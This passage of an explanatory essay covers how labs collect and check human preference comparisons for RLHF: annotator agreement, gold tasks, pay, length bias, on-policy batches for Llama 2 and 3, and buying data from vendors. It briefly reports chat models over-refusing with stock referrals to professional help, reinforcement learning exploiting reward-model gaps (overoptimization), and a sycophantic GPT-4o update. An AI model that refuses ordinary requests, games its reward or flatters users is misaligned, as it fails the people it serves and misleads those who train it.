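| Task | Pick the best of four | Compare two on a nine-point scale |
| Timing | During training | Between rounds of training |
| Shared questions | 5% of tasks went to five people | 10–20% of each person's tasks |
| Annotators' agreement with researchers | 38% on Reddit posts | 77% |
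| Researchers' agreement with one another | 61% on Reddit posts | 73% |

The agreement rates aren't directly comparable, because two people choosing at random agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. A simple correction is to subtract the chance rate from the agreement rate, then divide by the difference between 100% and the chance rate. On this scale, researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both years (0.48 and 0.46), but annotators' agreement with researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. The main text of the 2019 paper gives annotators' agreement with researchers as 46%, while its table gives 38%, but even the higher figure corrects to only 0.28. So the annotators seem to have come much closer to the researchers' idea of a good summary.

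The annotators may not have been wrong in 2019. In 2020, annotators again preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. The researchers examined 20 cases with a large gap between the two. In 13 of them, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. They concluded that the annotators' judgments were reasonable. On Reddit posts, copied openings did badly in 2020, as the researchers had wanted. But the researchers had also discarded very short human summaries, which were often poor, so the copied openings were compared with better summaries.

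The model also grew from 0.77 billion parameters to as many as 6.7 billion and started from a version already trained to imitate human summaries. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* credits larger models, more data, closer monitoring of annotators, and frequent feedback to them. The extra data can't have mattered much, since 64,832 two-way comparisons are hardly more than the 60,000 four-way choices behind each of the main 2019 summarizers. OpenAI did not report training the new model on judgments collected the old way, which would have separated the effects.

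### What agreement measures

An agreement rate can be converted into an error rate if we assume that every comparison has a right answer and that annotators make mistakes independently. Two annotators who are each right with probability p agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two equally accurate annotators make independent errors and agree 73% of the time, each is right with probability p = (1 + √0.46)/2 ≈ 0.84. A majority vote of three such annotators is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93.

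Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a rough test of these assumptions. If annotators and researchers were each right 84% of the time, replacing one annotator with a majority of three should raise agreement with a researcher from 73% to about 79%. The measured rise was from 72% to 77%. The assumptions seem to work fairly well for summaries, though agreement could also rise by about this much if annotators share some mistakes.

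The calculation also helps in judging a reward model, whose accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree with one another. InstructGPT's annotators agreed about 73% of the time, and its reward model predicted about 72% of their choices. If each annotator was right 84% of the time, a perfect reward model would have predicted 84% of their choices. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap when people compared political statements. Two judgments of the same pair matched 75.2% of the time, while the best possible scorer could have matched 87.1% of the judgments.

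### One label or three

Suppose a lab can pay for 12,000 judgments, the budget in *Clean or Annotate* (2021). It can label 12,000 comparisons once each, or 4,000 three times each and take the majority choice. If annotators are right 84% of the time, single labels give about 10,080 correct comparisons and 1,920 wrong ones. Majority labels give about 3,720 correct and 280 wrong.

The 12,000 single labels are probably a better purchase than the 4,000 majority labels. As a rule of thumb, a label with random errors is worth (2p − 1)² of a perfect one, where p is the probability that the label is correct. That makes the single labels worth about 5,500 perfect labels and the majority labels about 3,000. The single labels also cover three times as many comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. They found that doubling the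 data made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate, so tripling it might add 1.7 points.

This advice depends on how careful the annotators are. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) recommends labeling many examples once each if workers' quality is above a threshold and examples are cheap. *ActiveLab* (2023) found that repeated labels seemed vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong, at least when an algorithm chose which examples to repeat. Both papers studied classification, where there is usually a right answer, so their thresholds may not carry over to chat. Examples can also be expensive, and a lab that has paid a lawyer to spend several hours writing a task has more reason to pay for a second opinion on it.

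More data also doesn't help if the added labels are systematically bad. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) added 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a smaller starting set and found that its reward model hardly improved, while adding checked pairs did improve it.

Repeated labels are more useful for testing a model than for training it. A training set can contain thousands of scattered mistakes without much harm, but a lab deciding between two models needs to know whether different judges would find the same difference between them. Ziegler and colleagues therefore used three annotators per item in their final evaluations. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) suggests that three may be far too few. When the analysis accounted for each rater's consistent habits, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9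 to 20 on another.

### Disagreements about taste

Much disagreement between annotators isn't error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs, not counting cases where all of them had only slight preferences or none. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, the figure was 24%.

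In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer goes through considerations in 356 words, and the other is 53 words long. People who want advice and people who want a quick reply can reasonably choose differently, so training annotators won't show which choice is wrong.

The researchers read samples of these disagreements and recorded the causes, often more than one for each pair:

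| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

These percentages are approximate because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes. But errors clearly account for a minority of the disagreements, and even where an answer contained an error, some annotators may have noticed it and given it less weight than others did.

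This undermines the earlier calculation. Suppose two in five comparisons are pure matters of taste, on which people split evenly, and annotators agree 88% of the time on the rest. Overall agreement is still 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 88% ≈ 73%, but each annotator is right about 94% of the time on the questions that have an answer, rather than 84%. A lab that saw only the 73% might dismiss careful annotators. It might also pay for majority votes on matters of taste, where the result would depend only on which three annotators were on shift.

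A lab can always raise agreement between annotators by adding a rule, such as "prefer the shorter answer". That rule is sensible if the lab wants a terse chatbot. Otherwise, it only hides the fact that users disagree about which answer is better.

Reward models can also score one answer well above another when annotators disagreed about which was better. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's averaged helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. The gap between its scores for two answers averaged 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.22 points when they disagreed. The researchers propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range for divisive answers. It was considerably better than standard models at distinguishing pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. A lab would still have to decide how its chatbot should handle a divisive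 request.

### Gold tasks, repeats and reviewers

A gold task has a known answer and looks like ordinary work. For OpenAI's 2019 project, Scale AI taught the task to a few trusted annotators and kept examples that several of them agreed on. It mixed these examples into freelancers' work, adjusted how often each person saw them, and dropped people who did badly.

Gold tasks are best at catching annotators who aren't trying. Suppose an annotator must get 15 of 20 two-way gold tasks right. Someone who guesses every time has about a 2% chance of passing. A careful person who gets 95% right will almost certainly pass. But someone who is careful on half the tasks and guesses on the rest will get about 72.5% right and pass roughly half the time.

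Scale AI's gold tasks had two further weaknesses. Their summaries came from the original model, so as training changed the style of the real summaries, annotators could learn to recognize the tests. Trusted annotators also supplied the answers, so freelancers could lose points for avoiding a mistake that those annotators shared. If the trusted annotators habitually chose copied sentences, for example, a freelancer who didn't would have scored worse. A shared habit like this might explain why annotators agreed with one another on 46% of Reddit summaries but with the researchers on only 38%. On a simpler task, choosing cheerful text, they agreed with the researchers slightly more than with one another.

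An expert can check an annotator's ordinary work, but differences in taste make this slow. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many judgments an ideal inspector would need to tell a careful annotator from one who sometimes guesses. On three of four preference datasets, the inspector would need 100 to 500 per annotator. If each annotator produces about 1,000 judgments a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work, and a lab with enough experts to check that much might as well have them do the annotation.

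Liu and colleagues propose giving annotators some tasks twice and checking whether they make the same choice. Suppose a careful annotator agrees with an expert 70% of the time and with their own earlier choice 95% of the time. For someone who guesses on one task in five, these figures fall to 66% and 86%. By a standard approximation, a lab that wants at most a 5% risk of mistaking either annotator for the other would need about 1,500 expert checks or about 110 repeated tasks.

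Repeating tasks is a good way to catch guesswork, but someone who always chooses the longer answer, or who remembers the task, will easily pass this consistency test. Experts are still needed to catch consistent misjudgment.

Checks can also show whether the standards of a whole group of annotators are drifting. In most batches, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and human-written ones. A change in how often annotators preferred the model's summaries would have shown drift, but the rate stayed about the same.

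Reviewers can comment on an annotator's work as well as grade it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a later OpenAI project, a second annotator often gave the first annotator detailed comments, and the first could reply. A reply can show that the reviewer misread the task or that the guidelines are ambiguous, neither of which a score would show.

Annotators also need a way to stop the process. During the 2019 project, a programming mistake reversed the reward. The annotators had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce nothing else. The annotators could see this, but OpenAI's researchers were asleep and discovered it only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line halt production.

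### Discarding doubtful judgments

Deleting the judgments that fail a check often doesn't help. Stiennon and colleagues found that comparisons in which annotators had little confidence were less useful than the others but still worth keeping. They also found that leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the rest did not improve the reward model. However, the team did dismiss the weakest performers, so the remaining data may already have been good enough.

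Near-ties are a harder case. Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs with a clear winner, but *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that a model learned more from labels on pairs whose responses had similar predicted scores. A correctly labeled close pair shows the model a distinction it hasn't yet learned. However, the experiment used a model in place of human annotators and didn't account for the extra difficulty people have with close pairs. The result therefore shows how useful near-ties could be if judges label them well, and Meta's filter may still have been the safer choice for labels from tired annotators.

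### Paying for careful judgments

Checks can influence how annotators work if pay depends on the results. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a check with pay that rises steadily with the score. In their mathematical model, annotators dislike risk and choose how careful to be, while the lab sees only their results on n checked tasks. The lab does worse than if it could observe their care directly, but this loss shrinks as 1/√(n log n) with a bonus and as 1/n with steadily rising pay.

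Checking 400 tasks instead of 100 would cut the loss to about 44% of its former size with a bonus, but to 25% with rising pay. With a bonus, people comfortably above the pass mark also gain almost nothing from taking more care, and a careful person can lose the whole bonus through bad luck.

The model depends on the check measuring what the lab wants. If OpenAI had paid its 2019 annotators according to their performance on Scale AI's gold tasks, it might have paid them to prefer copying even more consistently. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour regardless of how many comparisons people completed, which at least removed the direct reward for rushing.

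### AI use and sabotage

Annotators can also have a chatbot do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost their work for this, and one said it happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three had worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts prohibit this and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

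A consistency check probably won't catch annotators who let a chatbot choose for them, because a chatbot asked the same question twice will often choose the same answer. They may even agree with their colleagues at a high rate. But the lab would be paying a human wage for AI feedback it could have produced itself for much less, and it wouldn't know which judgments came from humans.

Internal instructions require reviewers to look for AI use but forbid detection tools such as GPTZero, because "They are not reliable". The ban makes sense because a detector can falsely accuse more people than it catches. One document mentions projects with more than 10,000 contractors. If 5% of 10,000 contractors used AI, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would correctly identify 450 people and falsely accuse 475.

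Reviewers look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and their instructions are to judge the overall pattern. They are not allowed to tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would help others avoid detection. The rule is sensible, but it makes it hard for an innocent contractor to answer an accusation. There are no published figures on how often reviewers are wrong. The signs of cheating appear mostly in written critiques, so when a contractor only clicks on the better answer, reviewers have little to inspect besides timing.

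Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and admitted to sabotage. This person either chose at random or picked the worst answer, but doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

The doubt is probably justified if saboteurs are rare. If honest annotators are right 84% of the time and 2% of the workforce always reverses its choices, the share of correct judgments falls only to 82.6%. Gold tasks would quickly expose anyone who reversed every choice. A cleverer saboteur would answer the easy questions honestly and reverse only the hard ones, where the lab expects annotators to disagree.

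### Errors that annotators share

None of these checks works well against a preference that nearly everyone has, such as a liking for longer answers. Voting can strengthen such a preference, since shared tastes don't cancel out. In one of Stiennon and colleagues' tests, single annotators chose the longer summary 54% of the time, and groups chose it 61% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, and the longer summaries may actually have been better.

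Reward models can exaggerate people's preference for longer text. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators make small edits to improve summaries, then asked other people to compare the versions. When the edit made a summary longer, people and the larger reward model each preferred the improved version about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only about 65% of the time.

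Length is easy to measure, so researchers can correct for it. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from which systems wrote the summaries and how their lengths compared. They then calculated how often each system would have won at equal length. Suppose a chatbot's answers are twice as long as its rival's and win 60% of the time. If doubling the length would by itself produce a 60% win rate, the corrected win rate is 50%.

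In the summarization project, correcting for length reduced the trained models' win rate against human summaries by about 5 percentage points. The larger model still won about 65% of the time. Length also explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries. The method may overcorrect, since a longer summary can contain more of what the reader needs.

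A lab can treat formatting the same way by counting headings, lists and bold text. Lambert considers length and formatting easier to detect and reduce in training than flattery, which comes from human weaknesses that guidelines often don't mention. Lambert also warns that the opening of an answer can disproportionately affect people's choices.

Confident tone and flattery are harder to count, but a lab can adapt the test with edited summaries. For example, it can take a wrong answer about whether a mushroom is edible and write two versions that differ only in whether they sound hedged or confident. If annotators choose the confident version 60% of the time, a reward model trained on such pairs will score it ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 higher for tone alone. The lab can then add a rule to the guidelines, or add pairs in which the hedged version wins. It can handle flattery the same way, using versions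 that differ only in praise. But the lab has to suspect a bias before it can write a test for it, and OpenAI had no test for flattery before it released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested having annotators describe what is wrong with a summary instead of choosing between several. Two annotators may disagree about which fault is worst but still accept that the other has found a real one. Annotators would also at least have to look for faults in flattering answers.

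## Collecting new comparisons as the model changes

Even accurate comparisons lose value as the model improves, because training changes how it writes. Labs therefore prefer on-policy data, meaning comparisons between answers from the model they are training or a recent version of it. Anthropic described the method in 2022 and Meta gave more detail in 2023, so it was never much of a secret, but it is harder to say how much a model's quality depends on it.

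### How comparisons become outdated

Suppose an early chatbot rarely writes numbered steps, and mostly when a user asks how to do something. Annotators choose the answer with steps 70% of the time, so the reward model learns to score answers with steps about ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot to use steps more often, until it writes three steps even when a user asks for the capital of Peru. Annotators would dislike that answer, but the early chatbot never wrote one like it, so none of the comparisons train the reward model to score it lower. Comparisons between the new chatbot's answers would correct the mistake.

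Reinforcement learning exploits such gaps because it favors answers the reward model overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the reward scores, but people's opinion of the answers improves only for a while and then often gets worse. Researchers call this overoptimization.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a reward model becomes less reliable as the chat model trained against it changes, without collecting new judgments. They split their existing comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and then trained chat models against one reward model while scoring them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the reward model used for training gave higher scores. The true problem may have been larger, because this test would miss any mistakes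 the two reward models shared. The researchers attributed the problem to a shortage of comparisons between very good answers.

New comparisons help only if they include the kind of answer the lab wants. Many of Anthropic's early chat models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. For the harmlessness data, annotators had tried to provoke bad answers and continued the conversation with the more harmful of each pair. The reward model was therefore trained on many bad answers but very few thoughtful replies to troubling requests. Stock refusals scored extremely well, and the chat models learned to give them. Anthropic partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have annotators choose the best answer in future.

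Comparisons from other models are still somewhat useful. Touvron and colleagues at Meta began training Llama 2's reward models on public datasets, some of them built from forum posts, and kept them in the training data because they saw no sign of harm. A competitor who obtained a lab's comparisons could also use them to train a first reward model, but it would still have to pay annotators to judge its own model's answers.

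### One round of collection

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write out repeated collection as an algorithm. With the evaluation and prompt changes that Meta describes, one round has six steps:

1. The lab generates two answers to each prompt with its current models.
2. Annotators compare the answers.
3. The lab retrains the reward model with the new comparisons.
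4. It trains the chat model against the new reward model.
5. It evaluates the result against the previous version.
6. It changes the prompts to target whatever the model still does badly.

The first step becomes harder over time because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, and annotators learn little from comparing nearly identical answers. Anthropic dealt with this by using several versions of its model at once, taken from different rounds and points in training. Meta also had to keep adjusting the temperature. After reinforcement learning, the best value was between 1.2 and 1.3 when Meta sampled 10 to 100 answers to a prompt. A team that kept its original setting could have missed better answers.

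In the third step, the lab must decide what to do with the comparisons from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues tried using only the latest comparisons, pooling those from all rounds, and drawing a fixed-size sample from every round. Pooling worked much better than the other two methods. But by the fourth round the pool was four times as large as one round's data, so some of the advantage may have come from having more data. Most methods gained little after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

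These experiments used a chat model with only 410 million parameters, and a larger reward model replaced the human annotators. Simulated annotators don't get tired or change their standards, so a real project may need a different number of rounds. But the advice to pool comparisons matches what Anthropic did in 2022, when it trained new reward models on a mix of old and new comparisons.

The fourth step involves a similar choice between continuing to train the latest chat model and restarting from an earlier one. Anthropic restarted each time. Wolf and colleagues found this approach robust, whereas models that continued from a later version often failed to recover from early overoptimization. If a chatbot has started numbering everything, further training would have to remove the habit, but restarting with a corrected reward model avoids it altogether. However, restarting leaves each round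 less room to improve on the last.

For the fifth step, Meta used both the new version of the model and the previous one to generate answers for the next round of annotation, so the comparisons it was already paying for also showed which version people preferred.

Meta chose between candidate models mainly by their reward model scores and had people evaluate only the major versions. Automatic scores can be too favorable. Llama 2-Chat had overtaken ChatGPT by its third version when scored by Meta's own reward models. Its advantage was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, although the final version still won more than 60% of the time. In a human evaluation on different prompts, the largest model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so it won about 53% of the comparisons that had a winner.

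A team has to be ready to run all six steps before the first comparisons arrive. Lambert describes vendors delivering data in weekly batches, typically over six weeks, and warns that data a team can't immediately use in training often goes stale. A team that knows the procedure but still has to build the software could waste its first contract.

### Llama 2's weekly batches

Meta collected its 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat in 14 weekly batches, which grew enormously:

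| Batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per answer | Average tokens per example, including the conversation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 159 | 547 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 163 | 604 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 230 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 259 | 1,008 |

The first seven batches contained only 20% of the comparisons, so Meta spent most of its annotators' effort on its better models. This may not have been planned, since Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth in batch size to new annotators joining and existing ones getting faster. A small first batch is sensible either way, because a mistake in the guidelines or the software would have spoiled about 5,600 comparisons instead of 100,000.

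Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model, V1 to V5, on these batches. Up to V4, it used rejection sampling: the largest model generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta trained the chat model on the highest-scoring one. The smaller Llama 2-Chat models were trained on the same selected answers. After V4, Meta added the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

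At first, Meta's researchers trained each version only on answers from the previous version, so V3 was trained on V2's answers. V3 was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, which the researchers found by reading the poems. They then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. They say this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but they published no figures.

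V3 got worse at rhyming because of the answers it imitated, not the comparisons. If few of V2's selected answers rhymed well, V3 had few good examples to learn from, no matter how well V1 had rhymed. A team that had heard only that newer data is better could easily have made the same mistake, and would not have noticed it in an average score.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta repeated the process in six rounds for Llama 3. Meta trained the reward model on comparisons from every round so far. It trained the chat model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one without using a reward model. For DPO, Meta used mainly the latest comparisons, because they were closer to what the current model would write.

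The two answers to each prompt came from two different models, some of them specialists. To collect better comparisons on programming, for example, Meta took a partly trained Llama 3 and trained it further on a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. Meta also found too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in data from the early rounds, so it wrote rules to remove or rebalance such examples before training the next model.

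The paper gives less detail than its predecessor about the size of this work. It breaks the comparisons down by subject (82% general English, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tools, 5% other languages), but its table has no counts and no figures for individual rounds.

### Why later comparisons are harder

Meta's final helpfulness reward model predicted 63.2% of annotators' choices on the company's own test, where guessing would get 50%. That seems low for a model trained on so much data, but the alternatives did worse:

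| Reward model or judge | Meta's helpfulness test | Anthropic's helpfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's helpfulness reward model | 63.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4, asked to choose | 58.6% | Not reported |
| Open Assistant | 53.8% | 67.7% |
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8% | 66.8% |

The two public reward models, Open Assistant and SteamSHP-XL, were barely better than guessing on answers from Llama 2-Chat. This is partly because Meta's test was harder. Meta's own reward model scored 8.8 points lower on it than on Anthropic's test, but the public models scored about 14 points lower. The extra 5 points may come from Meta's training on comparisons between Llama 2-Chat's own answers. They may also come from Meta's reward model having learned its annotators' tastes and guidelines, which the public models weren't trained on. The public models were also built on older language models, so the table isn't enough to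 separate these explanations.

Meta's test was hard partly because it contained many close pairs. The reward model's accuracy depended heavily on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer. The last two columns below show what would happen if the mix of ratings changed between an early batch and a late one. The mixes are invented, but the accuracies are Meta's.

| Annotator's rating | Accuracy | Share of early batch | Share of late batch |
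|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 30% | 15% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 25% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 30% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 15% | 30% |
| Average accuracy | | 67.9% | 63.7% |

Average accuracy falls by more than 4 points even though the reward model is the same. A manager who saw only the averages might blame the annotators or the latest training run. Reporting accuracy separately for each rating avoids this mistake.

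In Meta's later batches, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell, because better models more often wrote two good answers. Anthropic saw a similar trend when it tested one reward model on comparisons from three stages of its project. Accuracy was 74% for the initial model, 70% for the version that picked the best of several answers, and 67% for the models it updated weekly.

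Near-ties also make data more expensive for a lab that discards them, as Meta did for Llama 3. With the invented mixes above, a lab that kept only the top two ratings would keep 60% of the early batch and 40% of the late one, so each usable comparison in the late batch would cost 50% more.

Harder prompts can bring back clear preferences. Two versions of a good chatbot will both explain photosynthesis well, but one of them may well make a mistake in a rota for twelve nurses that has to respect everyone's days off. Meta asked annotators to keep their prompts fairly simple at first and make them more complex as the model improved. It later checked the prompts' difficulty by scoring answers to those from each batch. The scores gradually fell, which suggests that the prompts had become harder. For Llama 3, Meta again made prompts more complex after each round, concentrating on areas where the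 model lagged.

Some pairs of answers will be nearly tied however hard the prompts are. Annotators agree less often on these pairs, and the reward model can't do much better than they do. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clear preferences matters most for improving the chat model. Bai and colleagues expected that once a model's answers were good enough, further training against the same reward model would bring diminishing returns.

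### Repeated and one-off collection

The most direct evidence for repeated collection comes from Anthropic. Annotators clearly preferred the models it had updated weekly to one trained only on the earlier comparisons. But the updated models had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test. They trained two chat models with the same settings and the same amount of data, on helpfulness alone:

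- one on about 44,000 comparisons between answers from the initial model;
- the other on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the project's three stages.

Annotators clearly preferred the second model. As the amount of data was the same, the improvement must have come from what the comparisons contained.

The newer answers are the most likely cause, but there are two other possible causes. The answers in the second dataset came from three kinds of model, so they were more varied as well as newer. The annotators had also changed. Bai and colleagues thought the annotators' quality had probably improved over the project, so they may have judged the later comparisons better. To separate these causes, Anthropic would have had to send answers from the initial model to its annotators again at the end of the project.

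After five weeks, annotators' preferences among the updated models still did not match the reward model's predictions. The researchers traced a significant part of the mismatch to the change in the models' answers, a problem that repeated collection had reduced but not removed.

InstructGPT easily beat GPT-3 even though most of its comparisons came from models that had only been trained to imitate demonstrations, which suggests that a lab can improve a model a lot with little repeated collection. This may have worked partly because OpenAI kept InstructGPT closer to its starting point than Anthropic kept its models. OpenAI's penalty for moving away was 0.02 and Anthropic's was 0.001, though the two companies' reward scores may not be on the same scale. A model that changes less needs fewer new comparisons but also has less room to improve.

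### The evidence for on-policy data

Lambert writes that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented". As evidence for the need, he cites the repeated rounds behind Claude and Llama 2 and an experiment he co-authored. He also notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" loosely, for comparisons from the current family of models and not strictly from the latest version.

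That experiment is in Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), *RewardBench 2*, which introduces a test for reward models. The researchers used each of 17 reward models to train the same chat model, an early version of the open model Tülu 3. Before this training, the chat model averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models.

| Reward model built on | Comparisons | Reward model's score on RewardBench 2 | Chat model's score after training |
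|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Tülu 3's, with or without a second set | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 | The second set only | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu 3's, with or without a second set | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest test scores but were the least useful for training. A team that picked its reward model from the top of a public ranking could have used a lot of computing power for almost no improvement. These models were the best at the simpler job of choosing one of 16 answers that the chat model had already written. Perhaps they judged the original chat model's answers well but became unreliable once training had changed those answers.

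This is good evidence that a reward model should be related to the chat model it trains, but weak evidence that the comparisons must be on-policy, because Malik and colleagues did not vary whether the answers came from the current chat model. One of the Llama-based reward models learned from the same comparisons as several of the Tülu-based ones, yet the chat model trained with it reached only 56.4, so the difference must come from the model each reward model was built from. Also, GPT-4o, not people, made the judgments in Tülu 3's set.

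A more direct test suggests that the best source of comparisons depends on how good the model already is. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) trained three models for two rounds each, trying every possible order of on-policy comparisons (between the model's own answers) and off-policy comparisons (between other models' answers). Llama 3 gained more from its own answers throughout, while Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, gained more from other models' answers. Zephyr, another open model, gained more from other models' answers at first and from its own afterward. This makes sense if a weak model seldom writes an answer worth learning from, while a strong one mainly needs to distinguish its good answers from its very good ones.

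A lab can also get much of the benefit without collecting judgments continuously. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which developers generate a batch of answers from the current model before they start or resume training, have them judged, and mix the results with older comparisons. Meta applied the same idea on a large scale with its weekly batches. But according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most existing implementations collect preferences only once, from models that don't change.

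The largest reported benefit comes from updating the models continuously. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that updates both the reward model and the chat model as each new set of choices arrives. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched ordinary training on 200,000 collected in advance. At that rate, a small team could get the same result with a tenth of the annotation budget.

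Only part of this gain comes from using newer answers. The system also estimates where its reward model is uncertain, chooses the comparisons that should be most informative, and adds a small positive amount to each reward. The researchers expect the advantage to grow to a thousandfold at a million comparisons, but they are extrapolating to fifty times more data than they used. Continuous updating is also hard to combine with careful checking, as OpenAI found with its copied summaries in 2019.

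## Working with vendors under confidentiality

Collecting preference data repeatedly takes a large workforce that can start on a fixed date. AI labs have relatively few employees, so they usually buy comparisons from vendors. A lab then has to tell the vendor what it wants from its model and where the model still fails, and the vendor often works for the lab's rivals too. A contract can protect the documents the two companies exchange, but it probably does much less to protect what the vendor's staff learn on the job.

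### A six-week purchase

Lambert, writing from the buyer's side, says the first step is finding a vendor, which depends on whom you know, much like getting NVIDIA's newest chips. Vendors can organize only so many people at once, so they favor customers who have large budgets, are well known or may place bigger orders later. They often discount the first batches so that training teams will keep buying.

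A new team has little bargaining power. Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor alone took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, so such a contract would have been less than a tenth of one percent of that. Lambert also says that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

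Next, the two sides agree on instructions and dates. Buyers have to book annotators for mathematics and programming weeks ahead, because vendors schedule people much as labs schedule jobs on their computing clusters. A team whose model won't be ready in time can't always postpone the work by a month.

The vendor then delivers data weekly, typically for six weeks. Buyer and vendor use the first weeks to narrow down what they want and how to collect it, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early data than the later data. By week four or five, the new comparisons should visibly improve the model.

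The table shows how a $500,000 budget might be spent on 50,000 comparisons at $10 each. The price and batch sizes are invented, but the stages come from Lambert.

| Week | Comparisons | Spent so far | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | $40,000 | Calibration |
| 2 | 6,000 | $100,000 | Calibration |
| 3 | 8,000 | $180,000 | Collection with revised instructions |
| 4 | 10,000 | $280,000 | First visible improvement, if all goes well |
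| 5 | 11,000 | $390,000 | First visible improvement at the latest |
| 6 | 11,000 | $500,000 | Largest gains |

If the buyer discards half of the first two batches, each remaining comparison costs about $11.10, which is a tolerable price for calibration. Suppose instead that the instructions accidentally favor long answers, and nobody notices until a model trained on the data starts producing rambling answers. A team that can train on the first batch as soon as it arrives might catch the problem during week two and lose two batches, or $100,000. A team that is still writing its training code in week four would lose $280,000, and its usable comparisons would cost almost $23 each.

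Before the first delivery, the buyer needs a working model for annotators to talk to, training code that accepts the vendor's data, evaluations that can detect an improvement, and a plan for acting on the results. Without these, the buyer can't give the vendor the feedback needed to improve later batches. Lambert describes how a team new to human preference data can reach the final weeks of collection with evaluation results that have barely changed, and still have to collect comparisons from models it has little confidence in.

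Lambert thinks labs have probably wasted millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model, and calls this "just the cost of doing business". Some buyers have since become stricter. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, describes developers who calculate the return on each purchase, run ablations (training once with the new data and once without it), and blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be a mess. Single orders of 1 million or even 10 million yuan (about $150,000 and $1.5 million) are now normal, so the tests are worth the trouble. But buyers can't run an ablation until they have the data, so it protects their next contract more than the current one.

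### What vendors say they contribute

Vendors claim to offer more than labor. Vijay Karunamurthy, Scale AI's field chief technology officer, said in Fast Company's *How Scale became the go-to company for AI training* that Scale repeatedly tests new versions of a customer's model to find out whether a change in its behavior is lasting or shallow. Scale also finds experts in obscure subjects and keeps the questions in its own benchmarks secret so that developers can't train for them. Scale sells these services, and Karunamurthy gave no figures for how much they improve a model.

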